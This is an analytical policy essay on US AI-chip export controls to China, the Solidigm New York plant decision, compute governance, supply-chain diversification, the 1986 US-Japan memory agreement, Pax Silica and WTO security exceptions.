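Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than they received. Records released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) list requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's BIS, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, or one for every 17 chips in those requests. Buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the real gap was probably smaller, but still very large.

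BIS approved more than 879,000 of the chips, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Few seem to have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the licences, granted between December 2025 and May 2026, were labelled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

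By then China was restricting imports itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 H200s each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Domestic chips were also taking over the Chinese market. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales amount to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. American controls therefore explain most of China's shortage of American accelerators up to late 2025, but Beijing's policy probably explains much of it since.

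The controls on machines may have a longer-lasting effect, because SMIC still has to make its advanced chips without EUV machines. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system of 384 accelerators had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used almost four times the electricity. This approach helps China use the chips it can make, but each system needs more wafers and HBM, which the controls make scarce.

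Smuggling has reduced the effect of the controls. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smuggling leaves few records. The middle estimate would be large compared with Huawei's production but small compared with what Chinese companies later tried to buy legally. Enforcement has also become a political dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of an investigation in Singapore.

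The controls have very likely reduced China's compute substantially, but nobody has measured by how much. Whether the delay is worthwhile is even harder to judge. Several months could be valuable if the United States used them to protect its computer networks or improve the safety of its AI systems, but much less so if American companies only used them to sell more subscriptions.

### Effects on American supply

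In a shortage, the controls can leave more compute for buyers outside China. Each H200 needs six stacks of HBM, so 879,000 H200s would use about 5.3 million stacks, plus capacity on TSMC's 5/4 nm lines, which are full. Manufacturers can use that memory and line capacity for other customers' chips instead. For the same reason, the lost sales have done Nvidia little harm. In the third quarter, its sales of licensed chips to China were only 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion.

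Toolmakers depend much more on China. In their 2024 financial years, Lam Research earned about 42% of its revenue there and Applied Materials about 37%. Part of this came from Chinese fabs buying machines early because they feared tighter controls, so some decline was likely anyway. But if a toolmaker that spends 15% of its sales on research lost $5 billion of sales, it would have to cut research by $750 million or accept lower profits. Less research would eventually hurt American fabs, because they buy the same companies' machines.

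*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers many kinds of controlled technology and predates much of the AI boom, so it is a better guide to toolmakers' losses than to Nvidia's.

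Retaliation can interrupt supply much sooner than lower research spending can. China answered the December 2024 controls with its ban on gallium and germanium, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures again on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A control that delays China's AI development by a few months could deprive American factories of an input that takes years to replace. Washington can reduce this risk by securing other sources before it announces new controls.

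Foreign companies may also redesign their products to avoid American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, European manufacturers began selling models without American components, so that customers would not need American permission to launch them. Accelerators are harder to replace because Nvidia's chips and software are so widely used, but the November rule gives buyers a new reason to try. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule sets no minimum level of American content. It can also apply when an existing data centre changes its customers, so a Malaysian operator that buys Nvidia chips today may need Washington's permission to serve a different customer in three years.

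China sought self-reliance long before the export controls, as their defenders often point out. It created its first national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan set targets of meeting 40% of its needs for key components and materials domestically by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Beijing's reluctance to admit Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 also counts against the idea that renewed American sales would keep China dependent.

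The Chinese government already wanted self-reliance in chipmaking before the US export controls, but Chinese fabs had little reason to risk their yields on untested domestic machines when they could buy better American ones. After the controls, they had to consider that they might lose their American suppliers. Chinese toolmakers gained customers, and with them the experience they needed to improve. The controls therefore probably sped up the shift to domestic machines, especially the simpler kinds, where Chinese firms were already close to being good enough.

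### The Solidigm plants in New York

The controls have also kept factories from being built in the United States. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off. It planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time, but it abandoned the site in December 2026.

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's flash memory business, including a fab in Dalian, China, for $9 billion. It took control shortly before Washington restricted exports of American chipmaking machines to advanced fabs in China. BIS at first made exceptions for foreign owners. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that BIS widened SK Hynix's standing permission in 2023. The Trump administration called such permissions a loophole and ended them in 2025.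 SK Hynix now needs an annual licence with limits on quantity, which lets it maintain the Dalian fab but not expand or upgrade it.

SK Hynix wanted to increase production in Dalian and use the revenue to help pay for the New York plants. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) describes how Solidigm's managers met Kessler and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in late August. The officials seemed eager for the New York investment. Nearly ten meetings followed, and the company redrafted its licence applications several times. It argued that it only wanted to fill empty clean-room space, but Washington saw this as a possible expansion. In late October Kessler still refused to allow more American machines for that purpose, though his department never formally rejected the application. The Treasury, which also had to waive limits on investment in China,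 was waiting for the Commerce Department.

Solidigm told New York officials on 3 December that it was withdrawing from the planned chip factory. The licences had still not been granted the next day, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The state governor's spokesperson blamed the Trump administration for failing to remove the obstacles to the project. Solidigm says it is considering sites around the world.

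The licences were a condition of the project, but getting them may not have been enough to save it. Flash prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. In October SK Hynix had suspended plans for a Solidigm share listing that would have helped pay for new plants. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that Anthony Picente, the head of the county government, mentioned both the missing licences and the federal tax credit that expires at the end of the year. If the whole $45 billion had qualified for the credit at 35%, missing the deadline would have cost Solidigm $15.75 billion.

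Kessler had a reasonable objection to the deal. The machines would have gone to Dalian first, and the New York plants would have opened years later, if at all. Once the machines were in China, Washington could not easily have taken them back if Solidigm decided not to build in New York, and Beijing might have seized them in a crisis. Officials could have approved the machines in stages as construction in New York advanced, but that would have delayed the income meant to pay for it.

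However, refusing the Dalian licence probably denied China little. China's Yangtze Memory Technologies already competes with SK Hynix in flash memory, which is much less of a bottleneck for Chinese AI than accelerators or HBM. The United States gave up a chance to diversify a market in which, according to the US Trade Representative, Korean companies have 51% of sales. The loss would not have affected supply for several years, since neither plant existed. An industry official told Lee that Washington was trying to expand its own manufacturing and restrict China's at the same time. Officials could have judged the licence more sensibly by considering how much Chinese capability it would add and how likely the New York plants were to follow.

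### Oversight of compute and dispersed supply

Export controls work because a few companies in a few countries make the essential machines and chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to AI policy in general. They argue that governments can oversee AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, governments can count chips and keep them from particular users, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. A government could use compute to learn who is training powerful models, support useful projects, or enforce safety rules.

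Making supply more resilient usually means spreading production across countries, which removes part of the fourth advantage. Suppose one country makes all advanced chips, and it has a 90% chance of enforcing an agreed rule and a 2% chance each year of losing its production. The table compares this case with one in which four countries each make a quarter of the chips and each have the same chances, independently of the others.

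| | One country | Four countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule covers all production | 90% | 66% |
| Average share of production covered | 90% | 90% |
| Yearly chance of losing some production | 2% | 7.8% |
| Yearly chance of losing all production | 2% | Less than 1 in 6 million |

Spreading production across countries protects very well against a total loss of supply, but it makes a gap in oversight more likely. How much a gap matters depends on the rule. A limit on total compute still works fairly well if it covers 90% of chips, but a ban on one very dangerous kind of model could fail if a single country refused to cooperate.

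Export controls and security of supply are most compatible when production spreads among countries that apply the same rules. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan reduce dependence on Taiwan while keeping chips subject to American controls. A leading-edge fab in a country that wanted to escape those controls would also diversify the world's supply but weaken oversight, as the growth of SMIC in China already does.

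Governments can also disperse one stage of production and oversee another. Every fab that uses EUV machines depends on ASML, so a few governments can influence who makes the most advanced chips even if many countries have fabs. Relying on one maker of these machines is less dangerous for supply than concentrating the fabs, because fabs could keep using the machines they have if new deliveries stopped. It is still a weakness, and a second maker in a friendly country would make supply more secure, but governments would have another company to supervise.

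Governments can also oversee data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies check their largest customers and report certain uses of compute to governments. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach to Chinese customers. Such checks depend less on where chips are made, so they can still work as fabs spread to more countries. But they need every country with large data centres to cooperate, including those that may resent American supervision.

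Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that poorly designed oversight could harm privacy and the economy, and concentrate power. A government that can switch off another country's compute to stop a dangerous AI project can also do so to win a trade dispute. Using this power often would, like other forms of coercion, push other countries to build supply chains beyond the government's control, leaving it with less influence when safety was at stake.

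## Self-sufficiency, allied supply chains and open trade

A government that wants a safer supply of chips can pursue self-sufficiency, allied supply chains or open trade. Self-sufficiency means carrying out every stage of production, and making every input, within one country. Allies can instead move production and purchases to one another, which politicians call friend-shoring. Under open trade, companies buy from anyone who will sell and rely on having many sources. Most countries mix the three. The United States subsidises fabs at home and leads an alliance on supply chains, but still gets most of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan.

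### Why two sites are safer than one

Suppose one factory makes a country's whole supply of a chip and has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If two factories with the same risk each make half the supply and fail independently, the yearly chance of losing the whole supply falls from 5% to 0.25% (5% × 5%), but the chance of losing half rises from zero to 9.5% (2 × 5% × 95%). The average loss is 5% of supply either way.

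Splitting production between two factories is usually worthwhile, because buyers cope much better with losing half their supply than with losing all of it. They can send the remaining chips to hospitals and power stations first and delay making televisions. If losing half the supply does harm of 20 and losing all of it does harm of 100, and each factory has an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the average yearly harm is 5 with one factory and about 2.2 with two.

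If a country relies on a single factory, moving it home makes supply more secure only if the home site has a lower total risk. A foreign site might have a 3% chance of an accident and a 2% chance of a political cut-off, or about 5% in total. Moving the factory home removes the political risk, but if the home site is in an earthquake zone and has a 6% chance of an accident, the country is worse off.

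| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing everything | Yearly chance of losing half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | – | 5% |
| Two independent sites | 0.25% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Two sites, with a 2% chance of an event that stops both | 2.1% | 5.8% | 5% |
| Two sites, each making a different essential part | 9.75% | – | 9.75% |

Two sites exposed to the same war are much less useful than two that share no risk. Splitting the stages of production between countries is worse than keeping them together, unless each stage has a backup. A wafer made in the United States that has to go to Taiwan for packaging can be held up in either place.

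In a 2021 study, Barthélémy Bonadio and three other economists modelled the pandemic's effects on 64 countries. They found that making everything at home would not generally have reduced the losses, because domestic suppliers were locked down too. In their model, about a quarter of the fall in GDP reached countries through their foreign suppliers.

| Arrangement | Protects best against | Still exposed to | Main cost |
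|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Foreign cut-offs and blockades | Disasters and mistakes at home | Small factories and less experience |
| Bloc of allies | Cut-offs by rivals | A war that hits several members, or members who keep their output | Dearer suppliers and possible retaliation |
| Open trade | The failure of any one source, if there are many | Chokepoints and coercion | Little spare capacity |

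Open trade does not always produce multiple suppliers. With open trade, chipmakers could buy helium from several places in 2026, but they could buy EUV machines from only one company.

### What self-sufficiency would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The report estimated that building a complete supply chain in each major region, large enough to meet the region's consumption at the time, would have taken at least $1 trillion of extra investment in total and raised chip prices by 35% to 65%.

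The two figures are roughly consistent. The world spent about $410 billion on chips in 2019, so the price rise would add $145–270 billion a year. Recovering $1 trillion over ten years takes $100 billion a year before interest. Interest and higher running costs would have to account for the other $45–170 billion, which is plausible if every region ran plants too small to be efficient.

The association's members had reasons to welcome the result, since they sold chips all over the world and wanted public money for American fabs without new trade barriers. BCG calculated that the United States would need over $400 billion in government incentives to make all the chips it uses. It recommended a $50 billion programme instead, and Congress approved about that much the following year. BCG expected this programme to produce 19 fabs in ten years, twice as many as without it, at a cost of about $5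 billion for each additional fab.

People should keep this interest in mind when using the estimate, though it does not make the estimate wrong. BCG priced a complete duplication of the industry in every region, which hardly any government proposes. A second source for a few critical stages would cost far less. For example, Goldberg and colleagues' figures implied that splitting production between two foundries would raise unit costs by about 22%.

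Even the full price rise might be worth paying if the danger were great enough. Chip sales are now around $1 trillion a year, so a price increase of 35–65% would cost $350–650 billion a year. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a one-year blockade of Taiwan would cost 5.3% of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion. If self-sufficiency prevented that entire loss and nothing else, its benefits would exceed its cost only if the yearly chance of such a blockade were above 6–11%. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because high memory prices have inflated chip sales.

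Newer estimates from international organisations cover trade in general. In a 2023 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues estimated that dividing world trade would cost between 0.2% and almost 7% of world output in the long run, depending on how deep the division is and how easily economies adjust. Some countries could lose 8–12% of their output if the division also cut off flows of technology. The OECD's *Supply Chain Resilience Review* of 2025 modelled the effects of governments pushing production back home. In the model, world trade fell by more than 18% and world GDP by more than 5%, and output became less stable in more than half of the economies.

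The extra cost BCG estimated was only 0.2–0.3% of world output in 2019. The comparison is rough, since BCG counted higher prices and the other studies modelled whole economies. But it suggests that even an extravagant chip policy would do much less damage than a general retreat from trade, so governments have good reason to keep their security measures from spreading to other industries.

### The US–Japan agreement of 1986

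Governments can also keep trading but agree on prices or market shares, an approach known as managed trade. The United States and Japan, already military allies, tried it with memory chips.

Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70% to 20%, and Japan's rose to about 75%, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). In 1985, a slump in computer sales made memory prices collapse. All the American companies that sold DRAM to others, except Texas Instruments and Micron, left the market. American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling below cost, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Irwin notes that Japanese firms were losing money too, and that weak demand explained three-quarters of the fall in American companies' revenue.

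The two governments reached an agreement in July 1986. It had three main parts:

- The US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company's memory exports to America, based on the company's costs.
- Japan's trade ministry, MITI, watched export prices in other countries to prevent dumping there. Under the text of the *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement*, exporters had to give MITI their costs and prices for each monitored product.
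- In a secret letter, Japan accepted that foreign companies could reach a little over 20% of its chip market within five years.

MITI had no legal power to set companies' output, but it pressed them to produce less in early 1987. Many companies evaded its guidance at first. President Reagan responded that April with 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Output restrictions then began to raise prices outside Japan, just as demand for computers recovered. By early 1988 American and European buyers faced a severe DRAM shortage, and spot prices roughly quadrupled within months, as Flamm (1993) recounts in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*.

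### Who caused the 1988 memory shortage?

The price floors themselves cannot explain the peak, because American contract prices stayed well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. Flamm considers three other causes. Producers may have underestimated demand and overestimated how fast their yields would improve. The Japanese government had discouraged output and investment. Or Japanese companies may have used their combined market power to keep prices high.

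American chipmakers favoured the last explanation and said they had warned of it. They argued that Japanese firms had driven out competitors with low prices and were now profiting from the lack of competition. Flamm's history casts doubt on this. When NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu tried to hold back production in 1981, Oki and Mitsubishi increased theirs and the attempt failed. Before 1986, joint restraint seems to have worked only when politicians and officials demanded it to calm American complaints.

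The agreement was meant to protect America from a Japanese monopoly, but it probably helped Japanese firms behave more like one by making it easier for them to restrict output. When demand weakened in 1989, they cut output well below capacity and kept prices above the American floors, although Tokyo had publicly given up production controls. One person told Flamm anonymously about private meetings where managers had printouts of every company's output and capacity. This is a single account, but it fits what executives told him openly about cutting production to stabilise prices.

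Japanese producers gained most from the price floor under the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement, reportedly making $1.2 billion on one-megabit DRAM in 1988 alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign rivals. It also did not account for the fall in chipmakers' costs as they gain experience. Flamm shows that even honest competitors may sell below average cost for part of a chip's life, so a rule against such prices also prohibits normal behaviour.

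By Irwin's rough calculation, the U.S.-Japan semiconductor agreement added 2,300 jobs in chipmaking and removed about as many in computer manufacturing. That is a poor result, but the effect is too small to support the stronger claim in Bartl (2015), *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, that the agreement crippled the American electronics industry.

High prices did attract other suppliers. The table gives Flamm's figures for the one-megabit DRAM.

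| Producers' home country | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 88% | 70% | 60% |
| United States | 6% | 14% | 21% |
| South Korea | 2% | 11% | 15% |
| European countries | 3% | 5% | 5% |

The first companies to make a new memory chip always lose share as others catch up, so the agreement deserves only part of the credit. But Irwin thinks it sped up the entry of Korean firms, whose exports it did not restrict. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Without that income, Micron, now the only company making memory wafers in the United States, might not have survived, although nobody can show this. If the agreement did save Micron, computer buyers paid for a security benefit that the agreement's critics could not have foreseen.

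The European Community also objected. It complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO's rules, and in 1988 a panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices to other countries was an illegal restriction. According to SUNS (1988), a trade news service, Japan's ambassador disputed parts of the reasoning, including the idea that official forecasts of supply and demand could restrict exports, but promised to comply. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reported that Japan would from then on collect prices only after the chips had left the country.

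American computer makers, led by IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard, organised against the price floors, and a new agreement in 1991 dropped the floors but kept the 20% target. Foreign companies reached 20.2% of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, which Irwin attributes to pressure from MITI and to American firms' greater efforts in Japan. The market-share target thus came closer to achieving its purpose than the price floors did, and it cost buyers less.

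### Pax Silica

The United States started a much larger group, Pax Silica, in December 2025. It covers the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, lists the seven founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 parties had signed.

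The Netherlands, home of ASML, joined Pax Silica in June. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, reported continuing tension over restrictions in the MATCH Act, a proposed American law. The EU signed the same month, and *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents this as a way to coordinate with trusted partners and create business for European firms.

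The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. It uses the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend" for cooperation on investment, technology and supply, and does not require members to hold stocks, deliver chips to one another or consult before restricting exports. Ten governments went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that all seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories planned five working groups, including one on supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation without the obligations of a treaty.

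Pax Silica has little funding so far. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or how much the department had spent. The full $250 million would be less than a thousandth of TSMC's planned investment in Arizona. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama.

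Some observers expect Pax Silica to become a club whose members control chokepoints, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis of India's membership. The State Department has described it as more about AI than semiconductors. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), calls it an exclusive small circle that is blockading the AI supply chain. The original declaration does not block trade with China. The restrictions on that trade come from national laws, most of them American, although the group could make it easier to persuade other countries to copy them.

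Members also get help buying American AI products. However, the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* points out that foreign companies apparently cannot join the consortia that will export these products under a related American programme. This gives partners that hope to sell their own technology less reason to become members.

Pax Silica could repeat a problem with the 1986 agreement. The group's members want to coordinate against "overcapacity" and "unfair dumping practices", which are close to the American complaints of the 1980s. The three largest memory makers are all based in member countries. If governments collected those companies' production plans to resist cheap Chinese memory, they could help the companies restrict supply, as MITI's data collection seems to have done. Officials could reduce this risk by keeping each company's figures from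 its competitors.

### What binds allies in a shortage

Allies can help each other most when chips are scarce, but that is also when each has the strongest reason to keep its own. Suppose two allies each make all the chips they need in a single factory, which has a 5% chance of failing each year. As before, losing half its chips does a country 20 units of harm, and losing all of them does 100. If one factory fails and the allies share, each loses half its chips, so the total harm is 40 instead of 100.

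The country with the working factory pays 20 for this and gets in return only a promise of similar help later. Ignoring the small chance that both factories fail, each year the pact has a 5% chance of saving a country 80 and a 5% chance of costing it 20, for an average gain of 3. The country needs almost seven years of such gains to recover the 20, and a government that faces an election in two years may decide not to wait.

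Even close partners have restricted exports to each other. In March 2020 Germany banned most exports of medical masks, including to other EU members, with which it shares a single market and a court. It lifted the ban after the EU introduced joint controls on exports to the rest of the world. These changes allowed companies to trade within the EU again but left countries outside it worse off.

The International Energy Agency, which oil importers founded in 1974, requires its members to hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. Its founding agreement also includes a plan for sharing oil if supply falls by 7%. Members have released stocks together several times. A similar arrangement could work for chipmaking gases, gallium and perhaps standard memory chips, but it would do little for custom chips.

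The United States has arrangements with more than a dozen countries under which each side asks its companies to prioritise the other's defence orders, though compliance is mostly voluntary. Civilian buyers have no equivalent, so contracts and ownership currently protect them better than diplomacy does. Sony and Denso own part of TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, and a carmaker with a long-term memory contract has a claim it can take to court, although a government could still override it.

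Mutual dependence can also discourage hoarding. If South Korea stopped selling memory chips to Japan, Japanese firms could withhold the photoresist that Korean fabs need. But the same dependence exposes each country to accidents in the other. Allies would therefore gain most by keeping these trade links and holding enough stock to get through a short supply interruption.

Promises between allies do not help if a member physically cannot deliver. Qatar and Israel both signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet the 2026 war stopped Qatar's helium supply and threatened Israel's bromine supply. Friendly countries in the same dangerous region are poor backups for each other because one war can disrupt them both.

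### Europe's strategic autonomy

The EU aims for what it calls strategic autonomy, the ability to act alone when necessary and with partners where possible. In its 2021 trade policy, the European Commission added the word "open" to signal that it did not want to make everything in Europe. For chips, open strategic autonomy is more realistic than self-sufficiency. Europe has few leading-edge fabs but makes machines, lasers and optics that every advanced fab needs.

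Those strengths give the EU bargaining power, but using it requires agreement among governments with different interests. National governments generally decide on export licences, and the Dutch government has the most influence over ASML. In the Nexperia dispute, relief for European carmakers came partly through a deal between the United States and China.

Joining Pax Silica fits the policy as long as the EU can still refuse American requests. If the Netherlands had to copy each new American restriction on ASML's sales, the EU would replace some dependence on China with more dependence on the United States. A useful test of autonomy is therefore whether the EU could bear the consequences of refusing either country.

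### The view from Malaysia

Malaysia has gained a great deal from selling to both sides. It is the world's sixth-largest exporter of semiconductors, according to Singh and colleagues, and has built the industry over five decades, mainly in packaging and testing. AMD and the Chinese company TongFu jointly own a packaging business in Penang. Nexperia added capacity in the country when it lost control of its Chinese plants. Moderate tension is good for Malaysia's business because buyers who want an alternative to China or Taiwan place new orders there.

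In 2024 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, offered his country as "the most neutral and non-aligned location for semiconductor production". Neutrality becomes harder to sustain when customers' governments set conditions. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips, after American officials worried that buyers were sending them on to China. The American rule of November 2026 nevertheless requires licences for accelerators going to Malaysia.

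A trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 went further. If Washington restricted imports from another country for security reasons, Malaysia was to adopt a measure with a similar effect or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysian critics saw this as giving up an independent trade policy. Four months later, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate, which removed much of Malaysia's reason to accept such a clause.

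Forcing neutral countries to choose between blocs could destroy capacity that both sides need. For example, a packaging plant that sells half its output to each bloc, and must sell 70% to cover its costs, could not survive the loss of either. Singh and colleagues rate tariffs and export controls as a disruption already happening, with a low to medium impact, and a regional war as unlikely but very harmful. The impact rating for tariffs and export controls would rise if neutral countries had to give up one bloc's customers.

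Singapore helped found Pax Silica but still trades heavily with China. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have also joined. Some smaller economies cooperate without the United States or China through the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership. In its November 2025 declaration (FITP, 2025), ministers planned national contact points for use in a major supply disruption. They, too, accepted no legal obligations.

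### The WTO's security exception

Small trading countries have the most to gain from rules that bind large ones. WTO rules generally forbid export bans and quotas and require members to treat one another equally. But Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms and in goods meant to supply armed forces, and action taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations".

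The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measures were plausibly connected to security. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency.

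In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had cited global excess steel capacity, which the panels did not consider an emergency in international relations. The same reasoning would make it hard to defend tariffs on mature chips merely because China produces too many. Controls on AI accelerators might be easier to defend, since governments can link those chips to supplying armed forces.

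The WTO rulings against the United States had no practical effect. The United States rejected them and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocks the appointment of its judges. The rulings cannot be enforced while the appeals are pending. China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but even if it wins, an American appeal could make that ruling unenforceable too.

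WTO rules still limit governments that agree to binding dispute settlement. More than 50 members, including the EU, China, Japan and Malaysia, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. Malaysia could therefore get a binding decision on a complaint against the EU, but not on one against the United States.

Article XI, which the GATT panel applied to Japan in 1988, also allows a country to restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of a product essential to it. A government that kept its memory chips for its own hospitals during a shortage might therefore not break any WTO rule. Allies that want a right to one another's chips during a shortage would need a separate agreement.
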